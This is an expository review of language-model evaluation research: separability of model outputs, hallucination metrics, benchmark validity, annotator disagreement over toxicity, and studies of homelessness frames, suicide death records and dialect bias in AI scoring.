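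Language models usually pick words partly at random, so one prompt produces many different outputs. If two models write nearly the same summary, a rater's choice depends on trivial details. If each model's own summaries vary widely, the choice depends on which ones the evaluator drew. The researchers combined both problems in a measure they called separability, which Swayamdipta later listed among the topics of her NYU talk. They drew five outputs from each model and used a text-similarity score to calculate the average similarity within each model's outputs and between the two models. Then

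separability = (the higher of the two within-model similarities) − (the between-model similarity)

Here are four test items with invented similarities:

| Outputs | Within A | Within B | Between A and B | Separability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models write nearly the same text | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Both models vary widely | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Each model has its own steady style | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
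| A is steady and B varies widely | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.60 |

The formula uses the higher within-model similarity because one steady model is enough to tell the two apart.

The researchers tested the measure by having 30 crowd workers on Mechanical Turk judge summaries of news articles and dialogues. They used 50 texts for each of four combinations of dataset and model pair, with three raters per text, which gave 600 sets of five choices. They called a set inconsistent if the rater had chosen each model at least once. Most sets were inconsistent when separability was 0.2 or lower, but fewer than half were inconsistent when it was about 0.4. Three language models acting as judges showed a similar pattern overall, with slightly lower consistency. But when the pair was GPT-3.5 and the older FLAN-T5, the model judges always chose GPT-3.5, while people sometimes preferred FLAN-T5. Two of the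 three model judges were GPT models, so they may have favoured their own family.

Separability depends on both the test item and the pair of models being compared. The news articles, from the CNN/DailyMail dataset, separated GPT-3.5 from FLAN-T5 well but hardly separated it from Vicuna, a small open model. The value of a test question therefore depends on the model, as it does for training data.

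The group also applied separability to Elo ratings, which come from chess and rise or fall after each comparison. They multiplied each change by

2 / (1 + e^(−6 × (separability − 0.4)))

Under a common setting, a win between two equally rated models normally adds 2 points to the winner's rating. With this weight, it adds 0.57 points at a separability of 0.1 and 3.43 at 0.7. In a pilot with the 600 sets of choices, the weighting narrowed the gaps between models. The group chose the constants themselves and had no true ranking to check whether the narrower gaps were more accurate.

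The study supports the claim that evaluators should check whether a preference would survive a new draw of outputs. It doesn't show that stable preferences are right, since a rater who always picks the longer summary is also consistent. The similarity score can also miss important differences. Two medical answers that differ only in the dose would have very low separability, yet a doctor could reliably choose between them. Such cases are a reason to take seriously Ghosh and her colleagues' own caution that discarding items with low separability may introduce bias. The experiments with raters covered only English summaries.

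Replacing people with a model as judge adds another source of error. In tests with nine judge models, *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) found that differences between the systems tested explained less than 5% of the variation in scores on two popular benchmarks. On three of four benchmarks, two judges and 30 questions gave more reliable results than one judge with any number of questions, because more data can't correct a bias that comes from the judge.

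### Metrics for hallucination

Developers who want to reduce hallucination need automatic ways to measure it, because reading every output is too slow. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared six sets of automatic metrics on four datasets of dialogue and question answering. Swayamdipta was one of its eight authors, most of whom were at Apple. The study included 37 models with 125 million to 70 billion parameters and five decoding methods (ways of choosing the next word). The comparison with human judgement used existing responses from two of the datasets instead of output from those 37 models. Begin contains labelled dialogue from older systems such as GPT-2, and HaluEval includes false answers written by ChatGPT.

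The table gives weighted F1, a score from 0 to 1 that reflects both missed hallucinations and false alarms. Random guessing scores about 0.50 to 0.56. Begin's three parts are CMU, TC and WoW.

| Metric | CMU | TC | WoW | HaluEval dialogue | HaluEval questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 as judge | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Ensemble of five metrics | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
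| Critic (a classifier trained on dialogue) | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| K-BertScore (similarity to the source) | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| Q² (questions checked against the source) | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| UniEval consistency (a trained evaluator) | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.54 |

GPT-4 did best on average and was the only metric well above chance on every dataset. The judge labelled "GPT-4" was GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model even then, so a current judge might do better. The other metrics worked on some datasets and failed on others. Critic did well on the kind of dialogue it was trained on but no better than chance on HaluEval. Q² did better on the study's main measure, which needs no fixed cut-off between sound and hallucinated responses, but was also uneven. The metrics correlated weakly with one another, and on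 Begin the UniEval evaluator tended to disagree with GPT-4.

Some of the good scores in the table are what the paper's subtitle calls a "mirage". The UniEval evaluator labelled all but one of the 2,950 CMU responses as hallucinated, and all but one of the 3,805 in TC. More than 80% of the responses in each set were unfaithful, so it scored 0.75 and 0.74 without telling good responses from bad, and it beat GPT-4 on TC. Annotation artifacts had given NLI models misleading scores in a similar way. The ensemble flagged exactly as many responses as UniEval on these two sets, so its scores there are equally uninformative. It also did worse than chance on HaluEval dialogue, so the paper's recommendation of ensembles seems too generous.

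This part of the study supports checking a metric against human labels on the kind of text where people will use it, and against the score for giving the same answer every time. Kulkarni and colleagues also concluded that models hallucinate less after instruction tuning, and when they favour the most probable words instead of sampling at random. Those conclusions are limited to the 37 models and depend on the same imperfect metrics. For example, the Gemma models often declined to answer. They scored low on K-BertScore for this, but higher with Critic and GPT-4 because a refusal contains no false statements.

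### Benchmarks and their intended use

A ranking can be perfectly repeatable even if it measures the wrong thing. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found that 15 tasks per benchmark closely reproduced a full ranking of AI agents, with a correlation of 0.93, and cut costs by an estimated 82%. It also pointed out that reproducing the full ranking does not make that ranking valid.

*BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026), which Swayamdipta and Daphne Ippolito co-wrote, presents a search tool that helps people check two kinds of validity in benchmarks. Content validity is how fully a test's items cover the ability it is said to measure. Convergent validity is how similarly different tests of the same ability rank models. The user describes a use, such as "programming in Python", and a language model writes three sample test questions for it. The tool then finds the items most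 similar to these questions among about 70,000 from about 20 benchmarks, and a model removes the obviously irrelevant ones. A search takes about five seconds.

To examine content validity, the researchers searched for 20 skills in several variants each. For writing a function in Python, the judge rated 87% of the retrieved items relevant, compared with 74% for C++, 29% for Java and 10% for Go. A company that writes its software in Go could therefore pick the model with the best coding score without learning much about how well it writes Go. The exact percentages are less trustworthy. Rust scored 48%, well above the far more widely used Java, which may reflect the judge's errors as much as the benchmarks' content. However, a simple keyword search also found large differences between variants, so the gaps don't come only from how the tool searches.

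To check convergent validity, the researchers ranked eight models on an established test and on the items BenchBrowser found for the same use. For one use, learning about the Hindu religion, the established test has multiple-choice questions, such as which god is associated with a flying elephant. The retrieved items included some from HellaSwag, where a model has to complete a text, such as one about how to learn about ancient Hinduism. Some of the top models on the established test fell almost to the bottom on the retrieved items. The micro-benchmark study had shown that small samples alone can reorder models, so the researchers also drew samples of similar size from the established test and measured how much the ranking changed. Many of the differences between tests were larger than the changes from sampling.

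The Hindu example shows that two sets of questions on one topic can test different skills, here knowing the gods and plausibly completing a piece of advice. The reversal therefore doesn't prove that either test is bad at measuring its own skill, but it does show that a label like "Hindu knowledge" is not enough to choose a model by. The eight models had between 4 and 14 billion parameters. Stronger ones might do well on both sets, but using them wouldn't supply the missing Go questions.

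In a small human check of BenchBrowser, ten people with experience in language processing made 4,260 relevance judgements across 71 uses. On uses that already had a dedicated benchmark, they gave the retrieved items an average relevance of 0.58 out of 1, while the model judge gave 0.88. The averages were closer on other uses, but in three of the five groups, the ten people saw only the uses with the best results from the model judge. Nobody checked the Python and Go figures by hand, and a language model also selected which variants of each skill to compare.

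The ten people often disagreed with one another too. Their agreement beyond chance was between 0.10 and 0.29, where 1 would be perfect, and most disputes were over whether an item was relevant or only partly relevant. Two people disagreed about whether a question about the emotion in a message was relevant to detecting emotional support in conversations. BenchBrowser is therefore more useful for finding questions to read than for giving a benchmark a validity score.

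## Studies close to real use: disputed labels, expert judgement and high stakes

People usually supply the answer key for a benchmark. Competent people often disagree on matters of judgement, such as whether a post is hateful or whether a death record describes a depressed person. Swayamdipta and her colleagues have worked on tasks that require such judgements in studies of toxic language, homelessness, suicide prevention and dialect. These studies partly answer her question of whether equal performance carries over to safety in an application. They are few, each covers a narrow subject in the United States, and they mostly measure how people or models label text. None follows what happens to the people concerned.

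### Who decides what is toxic

In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues examined how raters' identities and beliefs relate to which posts they consider toxic. In the first of two online studies, 641 people rated how offensive and how racist they found 15 posts. Five were anti-Black, five contained swear words, and five had no swearing or prejudice and were written in African American English, a dialect with its own grammar. The raters also answered questionnaires about their politics and attitudes, including one that measured what the researchers call racist beliefs, meaning denial of racial inequality or resentment of minorities.

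The higher people scored on racist beliefs, the less racist they found the anti-Black posts. The correlation was −0.57, so racist beliefs account for about a third of the variation in those ratings. The raters' own race mattered much less. Black raters gave the anti-Black posts an average of 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness, and white raters gave them 3.59. People with racist beliefs also tended to rate the posts in African American English as more racist, but that correlation was only 0.09, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation. The paper's abstract mentions both correlations in one sentence, although the first is far stronger.

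The correlation is strong partly because the questionnaire measures attitudes that some of the posts express. One of the anti-Black posts was "I don't get government benefits just for being white", and a person who expresses similar resentment on a questionnaire is unlikely to call that post racist. The result is still just as important for datasets, because such people also label data.

In the second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, with two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black raters for each post. The results for anti-Black posts were in the same direction as in the first study. Conservatives also rated posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist, though some of these posts contained swear words or slurs.

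Most datasets hide such differences by keeping only the majority's answer. In a made-up example, suppose 30% of one pool of raters and 60% of another think a post is harmless. If three randomly chosen raters vote, they will label the post "harmless" 22% of the time in the first pool and 65% of the time in the second. A benchmark would then mark a model right or wrong depending on which raters labelled the post.

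Sap and colleagues also looked for this effect in Perspective API, a widely used commercial toxicity detector. Its scores for anti-Black posts correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings given by people who scored high on racist beliefs, and at 0.17 with those given by people who scored low. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the researchers called this part a pilot.

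They recommended that dataset makers report raters' attitudes, and that models learn the spread of opinions instead of one answer. Swayamdipta later worked with Urja Khurana and others on such a method, Crowd-Calibrator (2024). According to the abstract in the DILL Lab's *publications*, it measures how far the model's label probabilities are from the spread of crowd workers' labels, and uses that distance to decide whether the model should decline to answer. It did as well as or better than existing methods on hate speech and natural language inference. This fits her 2023 proposal to teach models that people differ over hate speech. But when the model declines, a person still has to decide what to do with the post.

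### Experts as the answer key

Experts don't necessarily agree much either. In *OATH-Frames*, Ranjit, Joshi and colleagues (2024) studied attitudes to homelessness on Twitter. Four social work experts read samples of posts and defined nine "frames", such as criticism of the government, harmful generalizations about homeless people, and opposition to nearby housing projects. A post can have several frames. The experts trained two more people, and the six labelled about 4,100 posts unaided. For another 4,100, GPT-4 suggested the frames and the experts checked them. The team then trained a smaller model, Flan-T5-Large, on both sets and used it to label 2.4 million posts.

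To measure accuracy, the researchers had all six people label the same 280 posts. Their agreement beyond chance was a moderate 0.46. There was no agreed answer key, so the researchers compared each labeller with every expert and averaged the F1 scores. By this measure, experts scored 0.55 against one another and GPT-4 with expert checks scored 0.52, which the paper reports as a loss of 3 points.

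The paper's figures for individual frames differ from its overall averages. The averages include a tenth category, a filter for posts that express no public attitude to homelessness, such as those by people who feel politically homeless. The table shows the two sets of figures separately.

| Labeller | Average of the nine frames | Filter | Reported average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts against one another | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
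| GPT-4 alone | 0.51 | 0.04 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4 with expert checks | 0.57 | 0.04 | 0.52 |
| Flan-T5-Large | 0.57 | 0.00 | 0.51 |

On the nine frames, GPT-4 with expert checks and the trained model both agreed with the experts slightly more than the experts agreed with one another. The whole loss comes from the filter, which could be a serious problem for the large analysis. The experts had discarded 1,200 of their first 5,300 posts, and a model that can't recognise such posts will count them as opinions about homelessness.

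With GPT-4's suggestions, experts needed 29 seconds per post instead of 187. Some of this saving came from experts only removing the frames GPT-4 had wrongly suggested, without adding those it had missed. GPT-4 had found only 64% of the frames that experts assigned. People may also accept a suggestion that they would not have made themselves.

Perspective API, an existing tool, missed most of the posts that the experts had marked as harmful generalizations, scoring them below 0.5. In one of these posts, a person who dresses badly at home compared themselves to a homeless drug addict. The tool may work well on open abuse but still be a poor choice for a charity that wants to track this kind of stereotype.

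### Death records and expert review

In *Uncovering Intervention Opportunities for Suicide Prevention with Language Model Assistants*, Ranjit, Cho and colleagues (2025) gave models a similar role in suicide prevention, where errors could misdirect the work. For the National Violent Death Reporting System, a US government database, trained staff read coroner and police records and answer yes-or-no questions about the circumstances of each death, such as an eviction. The researchers had language models read written summaries of these records and answer 50 of the same questions. They ran the models on their own computers to keep the data private.

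The best model, Llama-3-70B, agreed with the staff 85% of the time on a test set with equal numbers of yes and no answers, where guessing would give 50%. Agreement was 98% on whether someone had pulled a trigger unintentionally, but only 67% on whether the person had a mental health problem, where the model missed 65% of the cases that staff had recorded. This weakness is not visible in the average but matters a great deal in suicide research, and the researchers advise against relying on models for such questions. Agreement was 82% on a random sample of records, but most of the circumstances are rare, so a program that always answered "no" might do as well.

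The staff's labels were not fully reliable either. A suicide prevention expert on the team reviewed 300 cases from six questions with low agreement, without seeing the staff's or the model's answers. Where the model and the staff disagreed, the expert judged that the staff's label didn't fit the summary in 38% of cases, compared with 13% where they agreed. Average agreement on these questions was about 67%, so the expert would reject the staff's label in roughly 21 of 100 cases and the model's in 29. The model was worse than the staff, but by much less than the raw agreement suggests. These estimates rest on one expert's judgement, and the staff may have been right more often because they worked from fuller records than the summaries.

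The researchers then added a question that the database lacks: whether the person had been in contact with a legal professional. Normally, experts first write a codebook, a detailed set of labelling instructions. Here, the model began with little more than the name of the question, labelled five summaries and explained its answers. The expert corrected only the wrong answers and gave reasons. The model then rewrote the instructions and tried five more summaries. After 25 rounds, Llama-3-70B reached an F1 of 0.80 on 634 summaries that three people had labelled. It scored 0.78 with a human-written codebook and 0.57 without a codebook.

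The paper compares 3.5 hours of expert time for this method with about four weeks for the manual one. The saving is probably large, but the first figure counts working hours and the second counts calendar time. The 634 test summaries also took three months to label. Swayamdipta told Bovitz (2026), in *Study Uses AI to Uncover a Hidden Link Between Legal Troubles*, that the team first looked for legal contacts by hand and could then use AI for the same task and "cross check how well it does against our own manual effort". This is her clearest public statement on how to establish that a model is reliable when no answer key exists. The AI method therefore still depends on manual work, at least until people have checked it on a new question.

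With the new codebook, the model found evidence of legal contact in 12.7% of 756,000 summaries, or about 96,000. (Bovitz gives about 10% of victims, close to an earlier count on fewer records.) The model inferred nearly all of these contacts from events such as a custody battle, and only 0.53% of summaries mentioned one explicitly.

For something this uncommon, a few false alarms can inflate the total. Suppose the true share is 10%, and the model finds 80% of those cases but also wrongly flags 5% of the others. The estimated share would be 12.5%, and more than a third of the flagged cases would be wrong. These error rates are hypothetical, but they are consistent with an F1 of 0.80 on a test set with a different mix of cases.

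Bovitz calls legal interactions a "potential cause" of suicide, which goes further than the evidence because the study has no comparison group of people who had similar legal trouble and did not die by suicide. The researchers propose training lawyers to recognise clients at risk, which assumes only that lawyers often meet such people. They cite an earlier survey in which 40% of attorneys had lost a client to suicide and 65% had never had training in prevention. They did not test whether such training would save lives.

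### One tweet at a time, or two

The form of a test can change its result even when the texts stay the same. In earlier research, described in UChicago News' *AI is biased against speakers of African American English, study finds*, models read short texts in African American English and in standard English and described the kind of person who would say each one. They described the dialect speakers in overwhelmingly negative terms. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), with Swayamdipta as last author, tested how models respond when they see both versions at once, as they might when ranking job applicants.

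They used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a version in standard English that crowd workers had written. Three models scored the tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence, rudeness and incoherence, first separately and then in pairs. For each trait, the researchers calculated

d = (average difference between the two versions' scores) / (standard deviation of those differences)

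By convention, a d of 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one. When they scored each version separately, all three models favoured standard English on nearly every trait. When they scored the versions in pairs, the gap grew on most traits, and d rose by an average of 52% for DeepSeek-V3, the largest model. In the paired scoring, DeepSeek-V3 gave the standard versions an average of 1.84 for incoherence and the dialect versions 3.24. Its average scores for determination were almost equal, at 3.03 and 3.00.

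A higher d can mean that the differences are larger or that they are more uniform. For DeepSeek-V3, the average size of the differences also grew, so the effect seems real. But it is less general than the paper's title suggests. Two other versions of Llama did not consistently show more bias in pairs when the prompt didn't name the dialect. The main experiment's Llama model refused about 40% of the separate requests but only 11% of the paired ones, so its two sets of scores cover different tweets.

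The prompts also differed in wording. The separate prompt asked only about a tweet's content, while the paired one listed the scores under "Person 1" and "Person 2", which may have led to judgements about the writers. The crowd workers had also changed spelling and punctuation as well as dialect. One original ends "its about to go down nite nite", and the standard version has "It's about to go down. Night night." These changes could explain part of the gap in incoherence, and careless spelling probably stands out more next to a tidy version.

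Naming the dialect in the prompt increased the bias of DeepSeek-V3 and the GPT model when they compared texts in pairs, but reduced the bias of DeepSeek-V3 and Llama when they scored texts separately. DW reported that in another group's study of dialect speakers, the bias also grew when the researchers told the models that a text was in dialect. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, Wu, Emami and colleagues (2026) found the same underlying preference for standard English in six other models with 14 to 70 billion parameters.

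Kondapally and colleagues also tried to remove the bias by training Llama to give both versions of a tweet the score it had given the standard one. With separate scoring, this reduced d on six of the 12 traits. In pairs, it reduced d on only four and increased it on the other eight. A developer who tested this fix only on single tweets would therefore overestimate how well it works for ranking people. Separate scoring is still the right test for a moderation tool that judges one post at a time.

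The researchers did not study any actual hiring or court decisions. A small, consistent gap in the model's scores could lead to a rejection if an employer interviews only the top ten applicants, but an employer who reads every application may never act on the scores.
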